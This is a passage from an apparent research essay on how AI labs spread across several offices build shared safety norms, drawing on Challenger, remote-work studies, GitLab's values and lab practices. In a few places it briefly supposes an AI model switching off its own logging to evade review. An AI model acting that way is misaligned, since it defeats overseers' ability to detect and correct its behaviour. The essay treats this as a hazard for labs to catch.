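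The *Challenger* call shows what migration can look like. Hardy relied on Thiokol not to recommend a launch that its engineers opposed. Thiokol's managers gave weight to Marshall's confidence in the joint. Lucas relied on a fax that Kilminster had signed. Each of them could point to someone else's assurance, while the crew, whom nobody had consulted, bore the risk.

Grabowski and Roberts proposed managing four things, and each has an obvious application to that night.

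- *Structure* determines who can stop a launch and who must hear of an objection. A rule could have sent the dispute straight to the launch director.
- *Communication* includes checking what a silence means. Reinartz could have asked Boisjoly and Thompson by name.
- *Culture* would have reminded all three sites that the people who want to launch have to show that it is safe.
- *Trust* would have made it easier for an engineer to contradict his own vice-president in front of a customer.

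These remedies are sensible, but Grabowski and Roberts derived them from earlier research on conventional and high-reliability organisations and did not test them on virtual ones. A follow-up article, *Reliability seeking virtual organizations* (2016), uses offshore drilling and the Deepwater Horizon disaster as its test case. It adds that reliable organisations need a fluid structure that can change in a crisis. It too ends with an agenda for future research, so the idea still needed testing seventeen years after the first article.

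### Supervisors whom workers seldom see

Better measurements come from people who work alone. A long-haul truck driver may go for days without meeting anyone from the company, and mostly knows it through a dispatcher on the phone. The dispatcher teaches norms, for example by sighing or saying thanks when a driver calls to say that the road is icy and the load will be late.

Zohar, Huang and colleagues surveyed truck drivers about their dispatchers and about safety climate for *A mediation model linking dispatcher leadership and work ownership with safety climate as predictors of truck driver safety performance* (2014). Over the following six months, they used satellite tracking data to count how often each truck braked hard, a sign of a near miss. Drivers who rated their dispatchers more highly also reported a better safety climate, which was associated with safer driving and, in turn, less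 hard braking. The braking data are valuable because they don't depend on what drivers say about themselves. However, the design can't rule out the possibility that careful drivers get on better with their dispatchers.

Whether people who work apart share a view of safety seems to depend on how their work is organised. In *Development and validation of safety climate scales for mobile remote workers*, Huang, Zohar and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 2,400 electrical workers at two American utilities. Workers under the same supervisor gave similar answers about safety, even though they spent much of their time away from them. Truck drivers' views of safety are more individual. An AI lab's home workers could resemble either group, depending on whether they work as a team or mostly deal with a manager one at a time.

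In the utilities, workers who reported a better safety climate also reported fewer injuries. However, *Safety climate and injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) pooled earlier research and found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than climate predicted injuries. After an accident, people revise their opinion of how much their employer cares. A lab could therefore get flattering survey results simply because it has not yet had a serious incident.

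The research on lone workers suggests that a manager can set norms over the phone. Staff will infer those norms from how the manager reacts, and an engineer at home who reports one odd run out of four hundred will listen to the reply as closely as the driver on the icy road does.

### Hybrid work in federal laboratories

American government laboratories employ people more like those at AI labs. At an online workshop in August 2023, several government laboratory managers discussed how hybrid work had affected safety, and the National Academies' *Workplace Safety in Hybrid Federal Laboratories* (2023) summarises the discussion. These are managers' impressions, and nobody at the workshop presented a controlled comparison.

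The clearest examples concern interruptions and newcomers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory saw more incidents and injuries when staff began returning in June 2020. Its speaker blamed the months away and the arrival of new employees, and the laboratory introduced refresher training before people resumed work. During the pandemic, Brookhaven paused its hands-on training for front-line supervisors, and some became laxer about the principles it had taught. Both laboratories had plenty of written rules throughout. Jefferson Lab, where more than 300 of about 800 employees were new, stopped all its high-hazard work after three near misses and held weekly forums with its leaders, each attended by about 100 people, to explain why.

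Oversight was harder to move online. The Department of Energy's Office of Science decided that certain high-hazard work would not go ahead unless the right people were on site, however important the work was. Two other speakers worried that hybrid schedules push safety chores onto whoever is in the building. But some oversight improved at Boston University's infectious disease laboratories, where committees that review procedures got better attendance online and could meet two or three times as often.

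The mentoring specialists at the workshop were cautious about remote mentoring. Kathy Kram of Boston University thought it could thrive, but said little research had compared it with mentoring in person. According to Belle Rose Ragins of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, studies of mentoring by email and occasional phone calls found that it passed on knowledge, though less well than meeting face to face. She saw socialising newcomers as a separate problem, and thought it was especially hard to build trust and give feedback on performance remotely. Kram suggested monthly meetings for people in similar jobs to discuss which safety requirements they most often broke or found hard to keep.

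At Sandia National Laboratories, a technician put a gallium arsenide wafer into an oven meant for silicon, and the wafer melted and gave off toxic gas. The technician raised the alarm in time. The investigation found that Sandia had two safety cultures and had mixed them up in this case. Researchers were supposed to use their own judgement, while technicians were supposed to follow each step exactly. Sandia redesigned its processes so that it no longer needed gallium arsenide or three similar materials. An AI lab has similar groups, and they can misunderstand each other even when they work at the same site and seem to share a culture.

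### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

The Rogers Commission thought Thiokol gave way because NASA was its customer. Staff at two offices of one AI lab have the same employer, so an engineer in London does not risk losing a contract by contradicting colleagues in San Francisco, but may still risk missing a promotion.

Communication tools have also improved since 1986. Today, McDonald could message Boisjoly while the line was muted and learn in seconds that the engineers still objected. But NASA's engineers used email heavily in 2003, and their managers still turned down the photographs. Better tools help most when people don't know that others disagree with them, and less when the person in charge knows but is not persuaded.

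Physical evidence is easier to agree on than evidence from an AI system. As Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure how far it has worn away, but it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning or just how the system works. Boisjoly had photographs, while an engineer whose evidence is one missing log in four hundred runs may have trouble convincing a colleague at the next desk, let alone one in another country.

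Barkett and colleagues also point out that AI developers think and publish about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. But NASA had mature procedures to drift from. No leading AI lab is much more than a decade old, and a young lab may have no rule like the O-ring constraint for anyone to waive.

AI labs also differ in where the hazards are. A truck driver who ignores ice may be the one who crashes, and a federal laboratory can confine dangerous work to a room and require a supervisor to be there. Staff at an AI lab can test or release a model from almost anywhere, and the people it might harm are mostly elsewhere. An AI lab that wanted to copy the Office of Science's rule would have to require the right people to be awake and reachable, which is hard when they live eight time zones apart.

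A shuttle launch was also a single, irreversible act. An AI lab can often release a model to a few customers first, watch what happens and withdraw it, so it may still be able to act on an objection it missed before the release. The lab loses that safeguard if it publishes the model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

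## Which methods build shared values at a distance?

When an AI lab's staff work in different places, they lose things like the chance to watch colleagues, hear their corrections and see how leaders take bad news. The lab can try to restore some of this as companies do, with induction sessions, online meetings, visits, written values, shared drafting and incident reviews. The studies of these methods looked at call centre staff, interns and, through a survey, software developers. Most measured whether people stayed or performed well, and none measured safety.

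### The first day

Woo, Endacott and Myers interviewed 30 people who started jobs from home between February and November 2020, and found that organisational norms were one of the main things they were unsure about. Some asked direct questions or searched the company's files. Others arranged unapproved in-person meetings, or discovered a limit by accidentally overstepping it. An engineer at an AI lab who learned norms by overstepping them might find out that the team investigates every odd test run only after dismissing one.

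A planned induction could spare newcomers some of this. In *Breaking Them In or Revealing Their Best*, Cable, Gino and Staats (2013) compared two versions of a one-hour first-day session at Wipro BPO, an Indian company that answers calls and chats for other firms' customers. New agents started in batches of 15 to 25. The researchers gave some batches a session about the agents themselves and others a session about the company. The rest had only Wipro's usual induction, which focused on skills.

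In the personal session, 96 agents heard a senior leader explain how the job would let them express themselves. They ranked 15 items by how useful they would be on a life raft, wrote about a time when they had been at their best, and used this to introduce themselves to their group. Each got two fleece sweatshirts and a badge with their own name. In the company session, 101 agents heard a senior leader and a star employee talk about Wipro's values, wrote down what made them proud to work there, and got sweatshirts with Wipro's name. The other 408 agents were the control group.

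Over about seven months, turnover was 27% higher in the company group than in the personal group, and 47% higher in the control group. After adjusting for age, experience, gender, location and customer account, the researchers estimated that agents in the company group left at 1.9 times the rate of those in the personal group, and agents in the control group at 2.2 times. The company session did not clearly do better than the usual induction. Callers were more satisfied with agents from the personal group than with those from the control group, though these scores covered only one customer account.

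The results are less precise than a total of 605 people suggests, because people who train together may also stay or leave together. If a batch has $m$ members and the correlation between two members' outcomes is $\rho$, then $n$ agents carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

agents who joined separately. With batches of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.05, the 96 agents in the personal group count as about 49. One unusually good trainer could have made a visible difference.

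Harvard concluded that one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, had manipulated data in at least four other studies and revoked her tenure, as GBH's *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports. Gino denies the allegations. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record who handled the data in their joint work, both co-authors state that she did not collect the Wipro data. Cable adds that they have the data and have replicated the results. Gino led data collection for the article's second experiment, a laboratory study of 175 students, and her co-authors do not have those data, so I would give that experiment almost no weight.

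Even if the Wipro results are sound, they are about keeping staff, not passing on norms. Cable and colleagues expect sessions about the company to change newcomers' values more. They also wonder how well self-expression suits surgical teams and aircraft carriers, where everyone must follow a reliable process. But they suggest that newcomers who use their own perspective from the start may offer more ideas, which labs also want.

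An induction could do both by having each newcomer, on the first morning, describe a time when they noticed something others had missed and then watch a colleague work through an old test run with a gap in its log. Wipro held its sessions on site, so the experiment did not test how well they would work by video.

### Half an hour with a senior manager

Regular online meetings could let newcomers working from home see a little of how senior people react. A large global company tried such meetings in summer 2020, when its North American internship went online for five weeks. *Virtual water coolers* (Choudhury, Lane and Bojinov, 2023) describes the trial, in which 1,370 interns in 16 cities were randomly assigned to five groups.

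| Group | Interns | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Manager meetings | 219 | A weekly 30-minute video call with a senior manager and three or four other interns |
| Intern meetings | 218 | The same call without a manager |
| Written questions | 223 | A weekly chance to send senior managers a question, some of which they answered on a forum |
| Group project | 192 | A weekly 30-minute task with three or four other interns |
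| Nothing extra | 518 | The programme's standard events |

The managers on the calls did not supervise the interns or decide who got a job. Of all the interns, 91.5% received an offer, which left little room for improvement. The economist David McKenzie reviewed the first version of the study in the World Bank's *Onboarding summer interns in a virtual work environment*. Interns who met a manager were 7.3 percentage points more likely to get an offer than those on the group project, and 4.7 points more likely than those who sent written questions. They were only 2 points more likely to get one than interns who got nothing extra, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

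These figures imply that interns on the group project did about five points worse than interns who were left alone, and those who sent questions did almost three points worse. The manager meetings therefore look good largely by comparison with these two activities. As a possible reason, Choudhury and colleagues note in their later version that such activities may help newcomers to socialise but also take up time.

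McKenzie also objects that the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. Five groups form ten pairs, and comparing each pair on three main outcomes makes 30 comparisons. Even if no activity had any effect, one or two of the 30 would still be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level.

The gains were largest among interns whose manager shared their gender and ethnicity. By 2023, Choudhury and colleagues had concluded only that the meetings may help when manager and intern match in this way or when the meetings are regular. Matched managers might be better role models. They might also have recommended interns who resembled them, in which case, as McKenzie notes, a company run mainly by white men would be helping the interns who needed it least.

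The researchers did not observe what people said on the calls. An intern could have four friendly half-hour calls with a senior manager and never learn how that manager responds to bad news. A lab that copies the idea should have the manager discuss a real case, such as a launch they delayed, and explain who objected and what the manager thought of the objection at the time.

Slack, the workplace messaging company, did something similar for its whole staff. It replaced monthly hour-long staff meetings with 20-minute updates every two weeks, and added online sessions in which staff could ask executives anything. Pamela Hinds of Stanford and Brian Elliott, who leads a research consortium that Slack launched, describe the change in an article republished by the human resources body SHRM, but they give no measure of what distant staff learned from these sessions.

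### Staying at the other office

Visits come closest to restoring what people learn by watching one another work. *Situated Coworker Familiarity*, by Hinds and Cramton, reports a qualitative study of 164 workers on globally distributed teams. When colleagues spent an extended period at the same site, they learned one another's working habits, abilities, personalities and actual roles, as well as the local culture. After they went home, they behaved like closer colleagues, which strengthened the relationship further.

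*Why Team Building Retreats Don't Improve Team Work*, from VSee, which sells video-calling software, retells one of the cases. A worker thought that a distant colleague was being rude to him in particular. When he visited, he found that the colleague was even ruder to the people on site. Cramton's students made the same kind of mistake about one another but never had a chance to correct it in person. VSee also reports that visitors gained more than their hosts. For instance, visitors learned who had unofficial influence on the team. An engineer from London who visited San Francisco could learn whom to message there about a missing log.

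According to VSee, Hinds also found that an intense week-long team-building retreat had no correlation with how well virtual teams worked together six months later. She explained that "we don't work in neutral territory", such as a hotel. She told Slack's *How distributed teams can optimize collaboration and connection* (2018) that companies still need to pay for occasional travel, and that she preferred visits to colleagues' own locations over large all-staff meetings. Fully remote companies such as GitLab and Automattic have no offices to visit, and her article with Elliott acknowledges that they rely on occasional gatherings.

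This evidence is suggestive. The study explains in detail how visits change relationships, but it was not an experiment, and companies may tend to send people who already get on. The finding about retreats is second-hand and comes from a firm with a product to sell.

A visitor also has to be there when something odd turns up. If a team meets a test run worth investigating once every two weeks on average, at random times, the chance of seeing at least one during a stay of $w$ weeks is

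$$P = 1-e^{-w/2}.$$

The figure is 39% for one week, 63% for two and 86% for four. A lab could do better by scheduling visits in the weeks before a launch, when staff run the most tests and argue about which results matter.

### GitLab's handbook

Writing values down costs less than flying staff to meet each other, and every office can read them on the same day. Written values also replace some of the remarks from which newcomers in an office learn what colleagues expect. GitLab, a fully remote company that makes a platform for software developers, has published unusually detailed values in its public handbook.

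Until May 2026 GitLab had six values, which it called CREDIT: collaboration; results for customers; efficiency; diversity, inclusion and belonging; iteration; and transparency. Under each it listed principles specific enough to act on. For example, it asked staff not to show surprise when a colleague admitted to not knowing something. It also let them make reversible decisions quickly but asked them to get more input on irreversible ones. An AI lab could use the same distinction when it decides whether to publish a model's weights.

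Some of GitLab's principles would need changing for safety work. GitLab wants staff to give negative feedback in the smallest setting possible, preferably a private video call, which is kind but means that nobody else learns from it. It partly avoids this problem by asking people to discuss disagreements about the work in public and letting them criticise senior managers in front of a group. GitLab also advises managers that they might keep criticism to themselves if an error is inconsequential, but a lab can't tell whether one odd run in four hundred is inconsequential until somebody investigates it.

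Even GitLab had trouble keeping its written values consistent. GitLab's *Audit and standardize CREDIT values usage across handbook and documentation* records that the company's mission page had left out one value, iteration, and split another into parts.

Then GitLab replaced the values. The software developer Simon Willison noticed the change "tucked away towards the bottom" of the company's announcement. The new principles, listed in GitLab's *Operating Principles*, are speed with quality, ownership mindset and customer outcomes. According to the *C·R·E·D·I·T values archive*, kept by someone who joined GitLab in 2020, the company made the change because it thought the rise of AI agents in software development called for a different approach, not because it thought the old values were wrong.

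*Add new operating principles page* (Pensworth, 2026) added 85 lines to the handbook, and anyone can still look up the change. This openness helps distant staff, who might otherwise learn late or never that head office had changed its priorities. But transparency is no longer one of the headline values, and a safety norm that existed only in a handbook could disappear just as easily.

### A code that changed no decisions

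A document can be clear, public and up to date without affecting what anyone does. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and to choose what to do in 11 dilemmas. About half read that the backbone of the company's culture was strong ethical standards. The others read that it was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and saw a short version of the code. Reading the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' choices in any dilemma.

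One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars were programmed to limit their emissions only when they detected an official inspection. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 (43%) chose to build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who did not see it. Because the sample was small, seeing the code could have lowered that share by as much as 13 percentage points or raised it by as much as 24. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a smaller, useful one.

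The test was also demanding because the control group, too, had read that the company cared about ethics. The participants answered questions about an imaginary employer, with no deadline and no colleagues to disappoint. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier experiments outside software development. Several found that a code reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal was associated with a clearer difference. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterwards had chosen to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students weren't randomly assigned to hear about the scandal, so those who knew of it may simply care more about ethics. Still, the result is a reason for labs to pair their written rules with real incidents, and to tell newcomers about a case before asking them to sign the related principle.

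### When leaders believe the document

An essay on The Fieldbuilder's Blog about AI safety organisations argues that written values can do harm. Leaders start to treat the document as evidence of the culture they have, when it only describes the one they want. If the document promises psychological safety, they conclude that a junior employee who feels ignored must be mistaken. They treat an anonymous feedback form as proof that they are open to criticism, whether or not they act on any. In what the essay calls "a one-way window", leaders who can see the whole organisation assume that everyone else can, so a junior colleague who asks a basic question feels incompetent.

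The essay is one person's argument and has no data, but the danger seems greater in a lab with several offices, because executives who seldom visit an office may know its culture mainly from the document they wrote for it.

GitLab and the essay disagree about when to assume good intentions. GitLab asks staff to assume that colleagues mean well, to counter the tendency to blame people's character that Cramton found in her students. The essay accepts this for a single slip, but warns that it becomes an excuse when the same person repeatedly causes the same problem. Both points apply at a distance. If staff in San Francisco don't answer a message from London, their London colleagues should assume good intentions the first time, but by the fifth unanswered message somebody should find out why.

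Defenders of written values usually argue that they help when a company uses them to make decisions. GitLab set out what each value required at each job grade. For collaboration, junior staff had to learn from their colleagues, more senior staff had to coach others, and the most senior had to get departments working together. GitLab's *Promotions and Transfers* describes a promotion process aligned with the company's values, and a study note, 1cademy's *GitLab Promotions and Bonuses Linked to Values*, records GitLab's statement that it always linked bonuses and promotions to its values. Schein ranks promotion above written creeds as a way to embed a culture, so he would expect linking promotions to values to work better than only writing the values down.

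The archive's owner found GitLab's CREDIT values "remarkably effective" and urges other companies to consider them. But the archive leaves out the tables of job grades, which its owner regards as "internal HR scaffolding". A company that copied the archive would get the values without the part that affected people's careers. We can't tell from GitLab's history whether the tables mattered, because there was no comparison group and the company may have succeeded for other reasons.

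An AI lab could record which value settled each launch decision. It could ask candidates for promotion to describe a concern they had raised or had helped somebody else to raise, though it would have to judge the quality of these examples or it would soon collect trivial ones. After an incident, reviewers could compare what people did with what the document says they do, and correct whichever was wrong. The Fieldbuilder's Blog recommends much the same approach, treating the document as a hypothesis about the organisation and any mismatch as data. It adds that staff will stop reporting mismatches unless they see something change as a result.

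### Writing the values together

People who argue over a text learn what their colleagues consider important, which staff in one office might learn over lunch. The BigScience project tried this on a large scale by negotiating an ethical charter. In 2021 and 2022, more than a thousand researchers from some 60 countries worked mostly online in the project to build BLOOM, an open language model trained on 46 human languages.

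The charter set out the project's values, some as ends in themselves, including inclusivity, openness and responsibility, and others as means, including transparency and multilingualism. It adopted value pluralism, the view that several values can be fundamental even when they conflict, so contributors from different moral traditions could sign it without agreeing on a single theory of ethics.

But pluralism does not determine which value takes priority when two conflict. Openness was a reason to let anyone download BLOOM, and responsibility was a reason to keep it from people who would misuse it. BigScience addressed this conflict in a separate licence that let anyone download the model but prohibited certain uses, such as spreading false information to harm people. BigScience also had no paying customers waiting for a launch, so the charter was never tested under the pressure that matters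 most in a commercial lab. It is a single case, and it can't show whether drafting the charter changed how the contributors behaved.

Hinds recommends shared drafting for ordinary teams as well. She distrusts "best practices" because what works in Silicon Valley may not work in Beijing or Heidelberg, so she suggests that a stable team decide together how it wants to work. She has also seen liaisons do well, especially people who have lived in more than one culture and notice when two groups misunderstand each other.

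Language differences can make it harder to build shared values. When Hinds and her colleagues set out to study cultural differences in global teams, about a third of the first 15 or so people they interviewed cried over teammates switching to a language they didn't speak. A lab that drafts its values in fast English discussions could end up with the values of its most fluent staff.

Arguing in writing and arguing about specific cases would both help. Two offices can both say they value responsibility and not discover until they discuss a case, such as a log found missing before a launch, that only one of them would delay the launch.

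### From a near miss to a new rule

In a blameless incident review, people ask how a mistake came to seem reasonable at the time, instead of whose fault it was. GitLab examines the circumstances and decisions that led to a failure, so that people can speak up without fear of punishment. In a lab whose staff work in different places, written reviews can replace the stories that circulate in an office and some of the corrections that people give each other there.

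Suppose an engineer working from home near Cape Town is checking the paperwork for a launch two days away. The safety tests finished at 2:10 pm, but the lab did not save the final version of the model until 2:14, so it tested the wrong model.

The engineer posts both times in the incident channel. The person on duty in San Francisco replies within minutes, thanks the engineer and pauses the launch, so nobody has to guess what silence means. The lab repeats the tests on the right version, which passes. No harm has been done, and a busy lab would be tempted not to look into it any further.

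Instead, someone from an uninvolved team writes a timeline of what each person did and what they could see at the time. The test script always picked the newest file in one folder. Three weeks earlier, the London office had started saving final versions in a different folder and had mentioned this to its own staff over lunch. The engineer in San Francisco who ran the tests saw a green tick beside a plausible file name. The launch checklist had an item for whether the tests had passed, but none for which version they covered.

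The timeline stays open for comments for two days, so staff in every time zone have a full working day to respond. A London engineer adds that the same thing nearly happened in March and that she fixed it by hand. If the reviewers had been looking for someone to blame, she would probably have kept quiet, and the lab would have attributed the second mistake to one careless person.

After a short call, the lab decides to change its release tool. The tool will compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model about to be released, and stop the launch if they differ. One named engineer has until Friday to make the change.

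The other sites still have to learn about the fault. The staff at Chernobyl never heard what had gone wrong at Leningrad, and an unread review on an internal website would leave staff just as uninformed. So one person at each site checks the local tools for the same fault and writes the result under the review. A month later the lab plants a mismatched file at every site to test whether the tools catch it. New recruits hear the whole story in their first week.

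The main argument for this method is its long use in site reliability engineering, which shows that it is workable but not how much it improves safety. A review also depends on somebody reporting the problem. Avoiding blame is easier when the cause is a folder than when it is an executive who set an impossible launch date. If reviewers write about "the schedule" as though nobody had chosen it, the lab will fix its folders without changing its deadlines.

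When a model switches off its own log, the incident is harder to review than a misplaced file because reviewers may never find the cause. They can still record who noticed, what the lab decided and what would change that decision next time.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Lost channel it replaces | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction built around the newcomer | First conversations with colleagues | Moderate for retention, from one experiment held on site | May teach few of the lab's own norms |
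| Online meetings with senior managers | Seeing how leaders react | Weak: a large randomised trial found no clear average gain over nothing extra | May favour newcomers who resemble the managers |
| Visits to colleagues' sites | Watching people work | Suggestive: detailed qualitative research without a controlled comparison | Costly, and the visitor may see nothing unusual |
| Written values | Overhearing what colleagues expect | Weak: an ethics code had no detectable effect on hypothetical decisions | Leaders may mistake the text for the culture |
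| Shared drafting | Arguing about priorities in person | Very weak: one case with no measured effect on behaviour | People can agree on words and disagree on cases |
| Incident reviews without blame | Stories and corrections | Long use in software, but little here to show the size of the effect | Covers only what somebody reports |

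## How do AI labs with several offices pass on their safety norms?

Large AI labs already use most of the methods in the comparison above. They interview for values, publish safety policies, hold company-wide talks and share a lot of internal writing. Most of what outsiders know about these practices comes from the labs themselves or from a few people who worked there, and very little of it addresses whether the practices work. No public source shows that an office's location affected a safety outcome at any AI lab, which is the main gap in the evidence on this subject. The public record covers where staff work, how the labs teach them, and how quickly one lab noticed when its models misbehaved.

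### Where the staff are

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a San Francisco address for its head office in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In late 2023 it had about 300, up from 85 at the start of that year, by the count of Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Growing from 300 to 5,300 takes

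$$\log_2\frac{5300}{300}\approx 4.1$$

doublings, and Anthropic fitted them into a little under three years, or one about every eight months. At a steady pace like that, people with less than a year's service would make up nearly two-thirds of the staff even if nobody ever left.

OpenAI has grown quickly too. Pasricha counted 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 later that year. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in June 2025, wrote in his essay *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined and more than 3,000 a year later. By then he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues.

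The staff who build AI models at the other large labs are harder to count, because Google and Meta report only their total number of employees.

| Lab | Main offices | Latest headcount | Attendance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco, with London growing fast | About 5,300 (September 2026) | At least 25% of the time |
| OpenAI | San Francisco, with a permanent London office since 2026 | Over 3,000 (mid-2025) | Three days a week, in job adverts from 2025 |
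| Google DeepMind | London and Mountain View, California | Not separate in Google's figures | About three days a week across Google since 2022 |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | AI staff not separate in Meta's figures | Three days a week for office staff from 2023 |
| Cohere | Toronto | 275 (2023) | "Remote-flexible", in its job adverts |

Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, leans more towards remote work. It has told applicants that it is very distributed and that remote staff can visit its offices. Hinds and Cramton found this kind of visit useful, but Hugging Face's job adverts don't include figures on how many staff make one.

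The large American labs are expanding most visibly in London. Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London* that Anthropic has taken space there for 800 people, roughly four times its London staff at the time. Google is moving teams into a new 11-storey building at King's Cross. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025.

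Constantin's figures imply that Anthropic had about 200 people in London, or around 4% of the company. If it fills the new space, at least three of every four people there will be new to the office. The original 200, and anyone the company sends from San Francisco to help, will have an unusually large influence on what the rest consider normal.

### One day in four

Anthropic's attendance rule is looser than those of its large rivals. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home*, citing Business Insider, puts the minimum at 25% of working time. Suppose two teammates both keep to the minimum and choose their days at random. They are in the office together on

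$$0.25\times 0.25 = 6.25\%$$

of working days, or about 14 days in a working year of 220. If they agree to come in on the same days, they get 55. A team that coordinates can thus have four times as much contact without anybody commuting more often.

Anthropic's minimum, a quarter of a five-day week, is 1.25 days in the office. At the online retailer described earlier, code quality barely changed at 0.6 office days a week and improved at 1.9. Anthropic's minimum falls between the two, so the study doesn't show whether it is enough. Many people presumably come in far more than the minimum.

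In August 2026 Anthropic told staff at its San Francisco offices to work from home on a Monday and Tuesday, after its security contractor, Allied Universal, warned that guards might walk out. The guards' union said it had neither authorised nor threatened a strike. According to Maxwell, neither Anthropic nor Allied Universal responded to requests for comment. The episode shows that the company could switch its head office to remote work at short notice, though two days are too few to affect anybody's norms.

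Maxwell also mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report of threats against employees at Anthropic and OpenAI. Such threats are a reason to keep staff away from a well-known building. The research on remote work doesn't cover this reason, which could eventually matter more than any finding about code review.

### What the labs do to teach their norms

The practices below differ in who vouches for them.

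| Practice | Example | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about values | Anthropic | Candidates' accounts |
| Regular talks by the chief executive | Anthropic | Company statement |
| Open internal writing | OpenAI | Staff account |
| Published safety policy with a responsible officer | Anthropic | Company statement |
| Safety staff spread through research teams | OpenAI | Company statement, with criticism from a former team leader |
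| Public benefit purpose | Anthropic | Company statement in a legal filing |

Little is publicly known about what newcomers learn in their first week at any of these labs. Screening at interview works only on people who apply. Current and former Meta employees told the BBC that the company moved workers onto AI teams with little warning, which they called being "drafted" (TechSpot, *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs*, 2026). A former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit. Meta declined to comment but has reportedly softened the approach since. People who arrive this way know how Meta works, but nobody selected them for caring about the risks of AI, and they may resent being there.

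Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spends at least a third of his time on the company's culture. Every two weeks he talks to the whole staff from a three- or four-page document, and he also writes and answers questions in an internal channel. Staff in London can follow both and learn how he reasons about decisions, which the interns in the trial of online meetings couldn't count on. They still don't see how he reacts to unexpected bad news, which Schein would consider more important.

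French-Owen's description of OpenAI contains no equivalent of these talks. Almost everything there ran on the messaging service Slack, and he remembered getting about ten emails that whole year. A newcomer in another city could in principle read most of what one at head office could, although permissions varied by workspace. He also found that the experience of working there differed between teams, with some always sprinting and others working at a steady pace. Schein would have expected such subcultures, and these formed even though the teams were not far apart.

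French-Owen thought OpenAI took safety more seriously than its critics assumed. He saw many people working on it, mostly on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and less on theoretical ones such as an AI seeking power. He regretted that OpenAI published so little of this work. If he was right, a newcomer who watched colleagues at OpenAI would quickly learn to take a biological weapons question seriously, but might learn much less about what to do when a model turns off its own logging. He was one engineer in one part of the company, which has changed a great deal since.

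Published safety policies give every office the same text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, who must make sure the company carries it out. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the role in 2024. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of internal safety leaders advises on each risk, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Google DeepMind's framework relies on review councils. A single named officer is useful in a scattered company because an engineer in any city can find out whom to write to without knowing how head office works.

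In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team that worked on controlling future, more capable AI systems and said it would integrate the members into its wider research. This could spread careful behaviour, since more engineers would have a safety researcher as a teammate. It could also leave each safety researcher alone among people with other priorities, where habits that people adopt only after seeing several others practise them (complex contagion) may die out. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that week and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

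### A purpose written into the company

Anthropic has tied its values to its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

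In *Form S-1*, Anthropic also describes a special class of shares for employees, who can vote on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, what staff believe about safety matters beyond their daily habits, because the filing gives employees, including those in London and Tokyo, a small formal part in deciding who controls the company.

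Mowshowitz was otherwise unimpressed. He thought Anthropic mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly and, to sound like a normal company, played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also considered the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A filing for investors has to follow legal conventions, so its tone is weak evidence of what staff hear at work. But thousands of employees were bound to read this one with interest, since it concerned their shares.

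### Ninety-hour weeks

Staff learn a lab's real priorities partly from the hours they are expected to work. TechSpot's summary of the BBC interviews reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during pushes that lasted for weeks. A former OpenAI technical employee, who worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC.

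French-Owen's essay also describes long hours. His team built Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in seven weeks. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, returned to the office at 7 a.m. and worked most weekends. He was proud of the result and left on good terms, so not everyone who describes such hours is complaining.

Amin Shali, a former Google engineer, made a different complaint on the record. He said Google had moved processors and memory to AI projects, other internal systems then failed more often, and engineers had to work through the night to repair them. Google declined to comment. If he was right, the AI race burdened people outside the AI teams, and a survey of those teams would not include them.

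A few interviews can't establish how many people work such hours, and workers with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter, but the accounts come from several companies and agree with one another. Long hours matter for safety because an odd test run takes time to investigate, and an engineer who has already worked 80 hours that week has a strong reason to dismiss it as a known glitch. Newcomers who find the office full on a Saturday before a launch learn how much the date matters, regardless of what the company's careers page says.

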